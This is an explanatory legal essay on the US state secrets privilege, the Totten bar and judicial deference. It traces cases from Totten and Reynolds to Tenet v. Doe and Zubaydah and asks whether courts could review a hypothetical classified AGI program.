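# State secrets and judicial deference: can courts review a classified AGI program?

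## How a lawsuit over a secret government program proceeds

The state secrets privilege lets the United States government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosing it would endanger national security. It is the best known of several rules and habits that limit what American courts will examine once the government says that security is at stake. Some of these rules end a lawsuit at the outset, and others keep evidence from the parties. Judges have also long accepted much of what security officials tell them about danger. Courts developed these rules and habits in cases about spies, military aircraft and wiretaps. The same rules would apply if the government set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human experts across most fields, in a classified program. Whether anyone could get a court to review that program would depend largely on ordinary civil procedure.

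### The stages of a civil suit

In a civil suit, one party asks a court to make another party pay, act or stop acting. Suppose a journalist believes that a defense agency copied her private messages without a warrant and trained a secret model on them. She begins by filing a complaint, which names the defendants, sets out the facts as she believes them and identifies the law she thinks they broke. She may sue the agency, an official or a contractor. Even if she sues only the contractor, the government can intervene and claim the state secrets privilege, as Elsea and Liu (2022) explain in *The State Secrets Privilege*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service.

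The defendants usually reply with a motion to dismiss. The judge takes the journalist's factual allegations as true, provided they are plausible, and asks whether they would entitle her to a remedy. The judge also asks whether the court has the power to hear the case. Suits over secret programs often end at this stage, before either side has had to hand over any documents.

If the case survives, discovery follows, in which each side can demand documents, send written questions and examine witnesses under oath. People who sue large organizations usually get most of their proof this way, because the organization holds the records. The journalist most needs to know which data the agency used. Only the agency can tell her, and the government is especially reluctant to disclose that information.

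The court then decides the merits, meaning whether the defendants broke the law. A judge can do this without a trial, by summary judgment, if the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Otherwise the case goes to trial. A plaintiff who wins gets a remedy: damages (money for a past injury), an injunction (an order to do something or stop), a declaration of who is right, or vacatur (the cancellation of an agency's decision). If the law does not offer the remedy a plaintiff asks for, the judge can dismiss the suit at the start, however bad the defendants' conduct was.

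The executive branch decides what is secret in the first place. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 gives the power to classify to the president, the vice president, agency heads whom the president designates, and officials to whom they delegate it. The official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The levels are confidential, secret and top secret, as the German broadcaster DW lists them in its coverage of the Pentagon's AI contracts. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, without a decision by any official. Courts take no part in either process. But to keep a classified document out of a civil suit, the government also has to claim a privilege, and a judge has to rule on the claim.

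Judges often make that ruling on material that the plaintiff never sees. A review is in camera when the judge examines something in private, usually in chambers, and ex parte when one side presents material without the other side being present or seeing it. A proceeding can be one without being the other. A police officer who asks a judge for a search warrant proceeds ex parte, since the suspect is not there to object, while a judge who closes the door to discuss a trade secret with both sides' lawyers acts in camera only. In secrecy cases the two usually go together. The government gives the judge a classified statement, and the judge reads it alone. This lets the judge check the government's claim without exposing the secret, but the plaintiff, who has a reason to argue against the statement, cannot read it.

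The journalist can also base her case on more than one kind of law, and the choice affects how much she needs from the government's files. A constitutional claim alleges that the government did something the Constitution forbids, in her case a warrantless search in breach of the Fourth Amendment. The judge decides independently what the Constitution requires, and she can use the usual discovery.

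A claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions, is narrower. It must challenge a final agency action. The judge decides whether the agency had legal authority, followed the required procedure and reasoned sensibly. This review is normally limited to the administrative record, the file the agency had when it made its decision, so discovery is rare. The act allows no damages, and it does not cover the president because the Supreme Court does not count the president as an agency. Secrecy makes an APA claim harder to bring because a plaintiff must know that an agency has made a final decision in order to challenge it.

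Plaintiffs often bring both kinds of claim on one set of facts. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued over its exclusion from government work, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the constitutional claims and the APA claims separately in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A court can also bar one kind of claim and allow the other. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a dismissed CIA employee could not use the APA, because Congress had left such dismissals to the director's discretion, but could still bring constitutional claims.

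### Where secrecy can stop the case

Secrecy, and judges' caution about it, can end a suit at six points. Two are named after Supreme Court cases, *Totten v. United States* (1876) and *United States v. Reynolds* (1953).

1. Standing: the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy, which is hard when the proof of the injury is itself secret.
2. The Totten bar: the judge must dismiss a suit at the outset if its very subject is a state secret.
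3. The Reynolds privilege: the government may withhold particular evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security.
4. Dismissal for lack of usable evidence: without the privileged material, the plaintiff may have too little left to prove the claim, or the defendant may be unable to use secret evidence that would support a defense (a valid-defense dismissal).
5. Absence of a damages remedy: a plaintiff whose injury lies in the past may have no use for anything but money, and the law often gives no right to collect it from federal officials who violated the Constitution.
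6. Deference on the merits: a judge who does reach the legal question may give the executive's judgment about security so much weight that the government wins.

Cases do not always follow this order. Government lawyers tend to raise several of these points in a single motion to dismiss. Elsea and Liu report that courts have let the government claim the Reynolds privilege as early as the complaint, before the plaintiff has asked for any particular document. A judge may prefer to start with the lack of a damages remedy, because deciding that question requires no secret evidence.

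The list mixes three things that people often confuse: a bar on hearing a case, a rule excluding evidence and deference to a judgment. Under a bar, the journalist's suit ends before the court decides whether the agency copied her messages or broke the law. Under a rule excluding evidence, the court can't consider the agency's records of its training data, and the suit goes on with whatever else she has, perhaps the unclassified testimony of a former employee, which may or may not be enough. Under deference, the court hears the case and the evidence stays in. The judge may read every page and still accept the agency's view that it needed the messages for national defense, on the ground that officials understand the danger better than judges do. For anyone who wants to stop the program, this can be the worst way to lose, because the court has held that the government acted lawfully, and government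 lawyers can cite the ruling in the next case.

The confusion is understandable. Excluding evidence can end a case as surely as a bar does, if no usable evidence is left. Deference plays a part both in rulings on privilege and in decisions on the merits, because judges give weight to officials' predictions of harm in each. Elsea and Liu, like many lawyers, also use "state secrets privilege" for both the Totten bar and the Reynolds privilege, although in its narrower and more useful sense the term means only the Reynolds privilege.

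### What the government is known to be doing with AI

Private companies now build the most capable AI models, mostly outside classified programs, where courts and the public have some oversight of them. Some of what is known about military AI emerged through litigation. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that The Intercept had sued to obtain about the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Secrecy is already growing in some areas. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its approach as ad hoc. If development of the strongest systems moved into a classified program, an engineer who thought the work unsafe, or a citizen whose data was used in it, would have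 to overcome the six obstacles before a court could decide whether the government had broken the law.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China, has proposed something close to this. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted to approve, begins its key recommendations by calling on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The two parts of this definition do not quite agree, and the second sets a much higher bar than matching human experts in most fields.

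The commission recommended that Congress give the executive broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top priority in the system that lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. So the commission had in mind private firms working under government contract at least as much as a government laboratory. That matters legally because contractors sue over contracts, and the Totten bar began with a claim for a Civil War spy's pay. Neither step mentions classification, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project implies secrecy. The recommendation has no legal force, and Congress has not publicly created the program.

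The federal effort that most resembles a classified AGI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but the resemblance is mostly rhetorical. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform, train scientific models on federal datasets and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. It does not mention AGI. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the stated aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

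Much of the mission is also public. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. The announcement uses the phrase "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", which is grander than anything in the order. The department's overview page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), describes an open models initiative and more than $800 million in commitments from partners.

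Still, the order leaves room for secrecy. The platform and outside collaborators must comply with classification requirements, and the mission's resources include national security sites. The Secretary of Energy reports on the mission to the president each year, but the order does not require the report to go to Congress or the public. Like most executive orders, this one disclaims any right that a person could enforce against the government in court. Someone who thought the department was ignoring the order's security rules would have to base a lawsuit on the Constitution or a statute instead.

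Government use of frontier models, the most capable AI models, extends further into classified work than Genesis does. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used "Claude Gov", a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is the tier above.

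By then, the department's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, had drawn 1.3 million users in five months. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported two more models on the portal in August.

Although companies supply the models in all these arrangements, the government runs them and already holds the evidence of how they are used. The court found that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. A plaintiff who subpoenaed the company about a particular military use might learn very little.

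Officials are also planning for AGI, though the public record does not show them building it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of Congress's yearly defense authorization act, required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the committee's job is to forecast AI development, assess what adversaries are doing and plan for advanced systems such as AGI, a term the statute leaves undefined. An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon to study and prepare for AGI's security implications.

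A classified AGI program, meaning a secret effort run or directed by the government to build AI that matches human experts across most fields, is hypothetical. No public document shows that one exists. That is the only evidence available, and it is weak because secret programs can stay hidden, as the Manhattan Project did until August 1945. The program's legal form is also hypothetical, and could be a national laboratory, a set of contracts like those the commission proposed, or private companies working under compulsion. The choice of agency, what officials would admit or hide, and every lawsuit against the program are hypothetical too. The commission's proposal, the Genesis Mission and the models on classified networks are real, as are the court decisions on earlier secret programs. Any forecast about this program has to rely on analogies to those decisions.

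## Suits whose subject is itself a secret

Of the six obstacles, the Totten bar leaves a plaintiff the least room to respond, because nothing she offers to prove can save the suit. The judge uses the complaint to determine what the plaintiff would have to prove to win. A spy who sues for unpaid wages, for example, would have to prove that the government hired him. If that fact is itself a state secret and a trial would inevitably expose it, the judge must dismiss the case before discovery begins.

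A court dismisses a suit whose subject is itself a secret, however strong the plaintiff's case is. The government does not have to show that the plaintiff is lying, that the claim is weak or that disclosing any particular document would be dangerous, and the judge does not weigh the plaintiff's need against the risk of disclosure. The government does not even need the formal claim by a department head that the Reynolds privilege requires, as the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, noted in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan, Inc.* (2010).

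### A spy's unpaid salary

The rule takes its name from *Totten, Administrator, v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on April 10, 1876. Totten administered the estate of William A. Lloyd, who had allegedly made a contract with President Lincoln in July 1861. For $200 a month, Lloyd was to travel into the Confederacy, count troops, obtain plans of forts and report to Lincoln. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, found that Lloyd had stayed behind Confederate lines for the whole war and sent Lincoln information from time to time. Afterwards the government repaid only his expenses, although it owed him roughly $9,000 at the agreed rate.

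The Court of Claims split evenly on whether Lincoln had the power to make such a contract, and dismissed the claim so that it could go to the Supreme Court. Justice Field wrote for the Court in *Totten* that a president could certainly hire spies in wartime and could lawfully pay them from a contingent fund. "Our objection is not to the contract, but to the action upon it," he explained.

Field gave two reasons for that objection, and much of the later disagreement about the bar comes from the difference between them. One was that a contract for secret service carries an implied promise of silence. Both sides must have understood that neither would ever speak of the arrangement. A lawsuit makes it public, so a spy who sues breaks the contract and cannot recover.

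Field's other reason was public policy, which he said forbids any suit whose trial would inevitably disclose matters the law treats as confidential. He compared a spy's secrets to confidences shared in confession, in marriage, and with lawyers and doctors. The comparison is imperfect, since the privileges protecting those confidences normally keep testimony out of a trial without ending it. Field thought the case for secrecy was stronger with spies, because even the existence of the contract was secret. He also feared that a secret service would become impossible if every agent who felt underpaid could sue. Spies would have to accept whatever the officials in charge of the fund chose to give them.

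### An ammunition depot in Hawaii

In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii/Peace Education Project* (1981), the Supreme Court relied on *Totten* against plaintiffs who had made no promise of silence, even an implied one. The Navy was moving weapons from several places on Oahu to West Loch, where it built 48 earth-covered magazines. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Navy had made a shorter assessment, found no significant effect and written no statement.

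Everyone agreed that the magazines could hold nuclear weapons, but the Navy's regulations forbade it to confirm or deny that they did. The plaintiffs sued in March 1978 to halt construction until the Navy produced an environmental impact statement. They complained that the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident so close to three air facilities.

The Ninth Circuit tried to avoid the secret by ordering the Navy to write a "hypothetical" statement on the effects of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch, without conceding that it would store any. The Supreme Court reversed. Most of Justice Rehnquist's opinion interpreted statutes. NEPA leaves public disclosure to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified material. Rehnquist then considered whether the Navy had violated NEPA. The Navy had to write a statement only if it had proposed to store nuclear weapons, and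 building a facility that could hold them was not enough. Nobody could establish in court whether it had made such a proposal, so Rehnquist, citing Totten, concluded that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

Rehnquist wrote that the Navy still had to consider environmental consequences, and that if it did plan to store nuclear weapons, Defense Department rules could require a statement for internal use only. Justice Blackmun, in a separate opinion that Justice Brennan joined, described the duty more firmly. He wrote that NEPA makes no exception for classified proposals, and that the military must publish any unclassified parts of a statement it can separate from the rest. He also thought the Freedom of Information Act was enough to decide the case, without *Totten*. Under either opinion, no outsider could find out in court whether the Navy had done its duty. Seven months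 later a federal court in California reached the same result for another naval weapons store, in *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982).

### The Cold War spies

The Court returned to espionage in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005). A husband and wife, suing as John and Jane Doe, said that the husband had been a senior diplomat for a country hostile to the United States. When the couple offered to defect, CIA officers allegedly persuaded them to stay in place and spy, in return for financial and personal security for life. They said the CIA later resettled them in the United States under new names and cut their stipend as his salary rose. In 1997 he lost his job after a corporate merger, and he said he could not find another because the CIA restricted the work he could do. The agency first told the couple that it had no money for them, and later that it had already paid them enough. The government neither confirmed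 nor denied any of this.

The Does avoided suing for breach of contract and argued instead that the CIA had denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The trial court also read their complaint as a claim of estoppel, under which a court can hold someone to a promise that another person relied on. Both the trial court and the Ninth Circuit let the case continue. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that Totten had become an early example of the Reynolds privilege, so a judge could protect the secrets item by item.

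All nine justices disagreed. Rehnquist, by then chief justice, wrote that the legal label on a claim makes no difference if the plaintiff can succeed only by proving a secret espionage relationship. He added that judges should not balance interests in such a case, because they would sometimes order disclosure, and even a small chance of that could frighten off people whom the CIA wants to recruit. Former agents could also threaten to sue to extract a settlement, a tactic known as graymail. And if the CIA had to claim the privilege case by case, observers might take each claim as confirmation that the plaintiff had been a spy.

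The Does had pointed to *Webster v. Doe*, which let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims. Rehnquist answered that the CIA had admitted employing that plaintiff, even though he was covert and sued under a false name. So a foreigner whom the CIA will not acknowledge can't sue it over a broken promise, even though a covert officer whose employment it has admitted can sue over his dismissal.

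The justices disagreed about what kind of rule they were applying. Justice Scalia considered the bar a limit on the courts' jurisdiction. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, stressed that judges had made the rule and Congress could change it. He thought the national interest might sometimes be better served if courts could enforce promises by officials below the president, with procedures to protect sensitive information.

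### The A-12 contract

*General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) involved the largest sums. In 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, which later became part of Boeing, a $4.8 billion fixed-price contract to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft for carriers. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years late and were spending $120 million to $150 million a month. They offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss if the Navy would cover their costs from then on. The Navy instead canceled the contract for default in January 1991. The companies had spent $3.88 billion, and the government had paid $2.68 billion of that. The Navy demanded about $1.35 billion back for work it had never accepted.

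The companies replied that their failure was excused because the government had withheld what it had learned in the B-2 and F-117A programs about building stealth aircraft. To test this defense, the government let ten members of the companies' legal team see secret material on the two aircraft. But at a deposition in March 1993, a former Navy official revealed military secrets that neither side's lawyers had permission to know. Lawyers quoted the testimony in public court filings, and security officials took a month to notice. More secrets came out at another deposition in July.

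The trial court then stopped inquiry into what the government had known. After several appeals, the lower courts held that the companies had defaulted and that secrecy barred their defense. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that courts could not do both. Justice Scalia imagined the government suing Lloyd's estate to recover money it had paid him for spying. He wrote that it would be "the height of injustice" to bar the estate's defense as secret and then award the government the money.

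A court should therefore help neither side when a plausible defense depends on state secrets, and should leave the parties where they stood on the day they filed suit. The government argued that the companies were already in default that day because a Navy officer had declared them so. Scalia answered that the rule concerns who holds the money and property, regardless of what an official has declared. So the companies could keep the $1.35 billion, but could not recover the $1.2 billion they had spent beyond the government's payments. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the government had any duty to share highly classified knowledge.

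Elsea and Liu treat the ruling as an extension of the Totten bar beyond espionage contracts. The Court limited the extension to government contract disputes in which each side has enough evidence to go to trial but too much is secret for a reliable judgment, and called it "the option of last resort". Scalia added that contractors can plan for the risk by negotiating the timing of government payments. The same advice would apply to a company building AI under a classified contract.

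### Strangers to the secret

Lloyd, the Does and the A-12 companies had all allegedly agreed to work in secret. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit divided over whether the bar also covers people who made no such agreement. Five men had sued a company that they said had planned the flights on which the CIA secretly took them abroad for torture. In 2009, three judges held that the bar covers only suits that rest on the plaintiff's own secret agreement with the government. The government might have invoked Totten if the company had sued the CIA for its fees, but the five men had never agreed to keep quiet. A federal judge in Illinois had taken the same view in *Terkel v. AT&T* (2006), a suit over an alleged secret contract between the government and a phone company.

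A year later eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit reheard the case, and the majority rejected both limits. It held that the bar applies whenever "the very subject matter" of a suit is a state secret, and that a spy contract is only one example. Catholic Action had nothing to do with espionage, and its plaintiffs had no agreement with the Navy. The majority reasoned that a trial would do as much damage to national security whether or not the plaintiff had promised silence.

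The eleven judges read precedent better than the three, whose analysis of the bar did not address Catholic Action. But Catholic Action is weak support for a broad rule. The decision rested mostly on two statutes, and Blackmun thought it unnecessary to mention Totten. In Tenet, the Supreme Court cited Catholic Action with approval but tied the bar to cases that "depend upon clandestine spy relationships". Even the eleven judges called the bar narrow, and a majority of them ended the case under the Reynolds privilege rather than the bar.

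### Secret subjects and secret evidence

The outcome of a suit depends heavily on how the judge describes its subject. In *Reynolds*, the bomber crash was public knowledge, and the widows of three men killed in it could try to prove negligence without the secret accident report. At West Loch, the plaintiffs could not prove a violation without proving the secret itself. Many cases fall between these two. The trial judge in *Jeppesen* described the subject as covert CIA operations abroad and dismissed the suit at once. The three appeals judges considered each claim separately and reasoned that the men might not need to prove that any secret agreement existed to show that the company had recklessly ignored the risk of torture.

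The same judges warned that the broad description has no logical limit. If a suit's subject is secret whenever officials have classified the truth of its allegations, the bar would protect every secret government action, including actions against American citizens on American soil. General Dynamics supports a narrower approach. Scalia noted that if the government gave two reasons for canceling a contract, and secrecy blocked the contractor's defense to only one of them, a court could still rule on the other.

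The government doesn't always need the Totten bar to end a case whose central fact is secret. Four Americans who had visited WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange in Ecuador's London embassy sued the CIA, alleging that it had unlawfully searched their conversations and devices. A federal judge let that claim proceed in December 2023. Soon afterwards, the court learned that the CIA would assert the state secrets privilege, according to The Dissenter's *Burying The CIA's Assange Secrets*. The judge dismissed the suit in February 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Assange visitors lawsuit against CIA dismissed by US judge* (2025) quotes his concern that merely forcing the agency to reveal whether it had gathered intelligence in the embassy could harm national security. The same reasoning would equally support dismissal under the Totten bar. Murphy argues in *The Chamber of Secrets* (2024) that courts have merged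 the two doctrines, which has led to a trend toward dismissing cases outright.

### Whether the rule is justified

The best argument for the bar is that some claims cannot be tried in secret, even by a careful judge, because the judgment itself would reveal the secret. An order to write an environmental impact statement for nuclear storage at West Loch would have revealed that the Navy planned to store nuclear weapons there. Private hearings and security clearances would not have prevented that, and the A-12 depositions show that such precautions also fail in practice. In its merits brief in *Tenet v. Doe*, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that spies know when they sign up that the government may deny any relationship with them if the arrangement comes to light.

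That last argument does not apply to the neighbors of a weapons depot, who accepted no such terms. For them, the bar means the government can break a statute without consequence if the violation is secret enough. The bargain is lopsided even for willing spies, because the agency that allegedly broke its promise decides whether to make amends. The Does appealed to the CIA director and to a panel of former agency officials, and lost both times. Leaving the parties where they stand also favors whoever already holds the money. The contractors in the A-12 case kept $1.35 billion, while the government could refuse to pay the spies without legal consequence.

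## How the government claims the privilege and how judges test it

When the subject of a suit is public but some of the proof is secret, the government can claim the Reynolds privilege over particular evidence, and a judge must decide whether the claim is valid. Officials say that a document is too dangerous to show anyone, but the surest way for the judge to check is to read it. The Supreme Court set the rules for such cases in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which no judge read the disputed document.

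### The crash at Waycross

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen people aboard. The widows of three civilian engineers sued in 1949 under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence much as a private person would be. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and for the statements of the three surviving crew members.

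The government did not mention military secrets at first. *The State Secrets Privilege: Relying on Reynolds* (Louis Fisher, 2007) traces its early objections to an old statute on the custody of department records and to the rule against hearsay. Judge William Kirkpatrick rejected these objections in June 1950 and ruled that the widows could have the report. Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter then formally claimed the privilege. He wrote that the plane had carried confidential equipment on a confidential mission, and that disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be against the public interest. The Air Force's chief lawyer, General Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security. He also offered to let the widows' lawyers question the surviving crew about anything unclassified.

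Kirkpatrick ordered the government to give him the documents so he could check, but it refused. A government lawyer had already told him that the executive's decision about military secrets was final. Kirkpatrick therefore treated the Air Force's negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000 in all. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighboring states, agreed with him in December 1951. The Supreme Court reversed in March 1953, six to three.

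### The claim and the test

Both sides had asked the Court for a broad ruling. The government argued that department heads could withhold any document if they thought the public interest required it. The widows argued that Congress had given up that power when it allowed tort suits. Chief Justice Vinson ruled on neither argument and relied on the law of evidence, which already recognized a privilege for military secrets.

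Under *Reynolds*, only the government can claim or waive the privilege, so a contractor who is being sued can do neither. The head of the department that controls the information must make a formal claim after personally considering the matter. This requirement discourages casual claims, although it takes little more than some of the department head's time. Courts have occasionally excused the government from making a formal claim. Elsea and Liu cite *Clift v. United States* (1979), in which the inventor of a cryptographic device could not get documents from the government even though the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had never formally claimed the privilege. The director had sworn that disclosing the documents would be a crime.

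The judge then asks whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret in the interest of national security. The government has to satisfy the judge that this danger exists, but it does not have to prove that harm would follow. Vinson adapted this approach from the privilege against self-incrimination. If a judge made a witness explain exactly why an answer would incriminate him, the explanation would amount to a confession. So the judge looks at the question and the surrounding circumstances, and accepts the refusal if an answer looks dangerous.

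How far the judge probes depends on how badly the other side needs the evidence. If a plaintiff has no other way to prove her case, the judge will usually demand a fuller explanation from the government and perhaps read the document privately (in camera). The federal appeals court in Washington approved such a reading in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) because the plaintiffs' suit depended on the information. If the plaintiff has other evidence, the judge probes less. Lawyers often call this balancing, which is a little misleading because no amount of need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. Whether the suit can continue without the evidence is a separate question.

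Vinson held that if the circumstances alone satisfy the judge, the judge should not insist on seeing the document, even alone in chambers. He thought the crash was such a case because the country was rearming, electronic devices had made air power more effective, and this plane had gone up to test one of them. The report might well refer to the device. He also thought the widows had little need for the report, because they had not accepted the offer to question the crew and nothing suggested that the secret equipment had caused the accident.

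That last point could as easily have helped the widows, because if the equipment had nothing to do with the fire, a judge could probably have separated the two subjects in the report. The surviving crew's testimony was also an imperfect substitute for the report. A survivor could describe the fire but might know little about the plane's maintenance, and the Air Force would have decided which answers were classified.

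Vinson insisted that judges could not surrender control of the evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". Fisher replies that a judge who has not seen the document cannot detect caprice. He also disputes that showing a document to a judge amounts to disclosing it. In *Cresmer v. United States* (1949), another suit over a fatal military air crash, the judge read the Navy's investigation report, found no military secret in it and let the plaintiff have it. The release does not seem to have harmed security. The three dissenters in *Reynolds* would have upheld the lower courts, broadly for the reasons the Third Circuit had given.

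Secrecy can hurt the government more in criminal cases, where withholding evidence the defendant needs can force it to drop the prosecution. The widows asked for a similar rule. Vinson refused, reasoning that the government was a defendant in their case and could be sued only on terms it had accepted.

### What the accident report contained

After the ruling, the widows' lawyers questioned the surviving crew and then settled for $170,000, about three quarters of the original award. The report stayed closed until 1996, when the Air Force opened its accident reports from 1955 and earlier. In February 2000 Judith Palya Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, typed "B29 + accident" into a search engine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened*, the search led her to a man who sold old accident reports, and she bought 220 pages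 and 15 photographs for $63.

Loether had hoped to learn about her father's secret work, but she found almost nothing about it except a mention of removing secret equipment from the crash site. She did learn that the Air Force had not installed the heat shields meant to reduce the risk of engine fires, and that the pilot had shut down the wrong engine. Fisher adds that nobody had briefed the civilians on using parachutes or escaping the plane in an emergency. During the original suit, the widows had asked whether the Air Force had prescribed any changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating. The government had answered no, which the report showed to be false.

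In 2003 Loether and members of the other two families asked the Supreme Court to correct its judgment on the ground of fraud. Inside the Air Force (2003) reported that they argued in their petition that the papers did not describe the secret mission. The Court refused their request without explanation. They then sued in a federal trial court for the money their families had given up in the settlement, which came to more than $1 million with interest. They lost there and on appeal.

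The Third Circuit's *Herring v. United States* (2005) set a very high standard for reopening a case that had ended fifty years earlier. The families had to show that an officer of the court, such as a lawyer, had intentionally committed a fraud that was directed at the court and deceived it. Because they accused Finletter and Harmon of lying under oath, they also had to show that the sworn statements could not reasonably be read as true.

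The fraud claim then depended largely on what "its" meant in Finletter's phrases "its mission" and "its operation". The families took it to mean the secret equipment, which the report barely mentioned, while the government took it to mean the airplane, whose engine trouble the report described at length. Judge Aldisert thought the government's reading more natural, because an airplane has a mission and a piece of equipment does not. The widows' own brief in 1952 had read the sentence the same way. Since Finletter's statement could be read as true, there was no perjury and so no fraud.

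The trial judge, Legrome Davis, had found that the report detailed the B-29's mechanical faults and the remedies the Air Force had ordered, which could have helped an enemy in 1950. The report also named the electronics squadron in charge of the project and recorded that the mission needed a plane able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more. The families suspected that officials had set up a test case to win a broad privilege. In its Supreme Court brief in *Herring v. United States*, the Department of Justice answered that government lawyers had devoted only a few pages to military secrets in 1952 because they were mainly arguing for a much wider power to withhold documents. The Court declined to hear the case in 2006.

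Fisher considers all this irrelevant. Newspapers reported the day after the crash that the plane carried secret equipment, and he finds no military secret in the accident report. He thinks the Supreme Court risked being fooled and was in fact fooled.

The government's reading is good enough to defeat an accusation of fraud, but it is a much less convincing defense of the 1953 decision, which rested on the danger that the report would refer to the electronic equipment. The report did contain a few such references, so Vinson's prediction was literally correct. But a judge could have blacked them out and given the widows the account of the engine fire, unless the engine details were dangerous too, as Davis believed. That view is hard to reconcile with the government's own brief, in which the government faulted the widows for settling instead of going to trial and said there was no sign that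 the history of engine fires in B-29s had been classified. Aldisert did not decide whether the report contained real secrets, because his reading of Finletter's claim made that unnecessary.

### Harmless details and the mosaic theory

Aldisert added in a footnote that if he had needed to decide that question, he would have deferred to the government to some extent. He wrote that it was almost impossible to know which seemingly insignificant details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. This is a form of the mosaic theory, the argument that harmless-looking facts must stay secret because an adversary could combine them.

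The theory makes some sense. A classified AGI program might publish nothing about its models, yet a foreign analyst might still estimate how large a model it was training and when it would be ready by combining an electricity bill, an order for chips and a list of job openings. Each document would look unimportant on its own, and a judge who saw only the electricity bill would have little reason to keep it secret.

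The mosaic theory also means that a judge can't settle the matter just by reading the disputed evidence. The *Reynolds* test concerns the danger of disclosing particular evidence, which a judge who doubts the government can read. Under the mosaic theory, the danger depends on how a document fits with others that the judge has not seen, and perhaps with facts that only a foreign intelligence service knows. Officials know far more than judges about that other information, so judges tend to accept their word.

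The mosaic theory also makes redaction harder to defend. Elsea and Liu report that courts try to separate secret from ordinary material where they can, but that some have doubted the wisdom of releasing the rest of a document in case it reveals the secret. The theory has no obvious limit, since almost any fact about a program could help reveal a secret when combined with others. A judge can reasonably ask officials to describe, in camera if necessary, what the facts would reveal together. If they can't, the theory adds nothing to the bare claim that disclosure is dangerous.

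According to the Los Angeles Times, the government invoked the privilege five times between 1953 and 1970 and 50 times between 1970 and 1994. Officials have used it to withhold paperwork on a mail truck after an accident, and the FBI's file on a sixth grader who had received many letters from abroad because of his school project, an encyclopedia.

### A secret that was already public

In 2022 the Supreme Court considered whether the privilege can protect a fact that newspapers, a foreign court and much of the public already believe. Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA had taken for a senior al Qaeda figure, was captured in Pakistan in 2002. The CIA held him at secret sites abroad and tortured him. The European Court of Human Rights found that one of the sites was in Poland, and Polish prosecutors reopened an investigation into whether Polish officials had been involved. The United States refused to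 help them.

Zubaydah then asked an American court to order testimony and documents from James Mitchell and John Jessen, the former CIA contractors who designed the interrogation program. Both had testified about it elsewhere, and Mitchell had published a memoir, but neither had named the countries involved. Twelve of Zubaydah's thirteen requests for documents mentioned Poland.

The trial judge doubted that merely confirming the Polish site would endanger national security, but he dismissed the request because he thought the useful evidence was too hard to separate from protected details. The Ninth Circuit partly disagreed. It reasoned that a fact the public already knows is no longer a secret, and that two private citizens could not confirm anything on the government's behalf.

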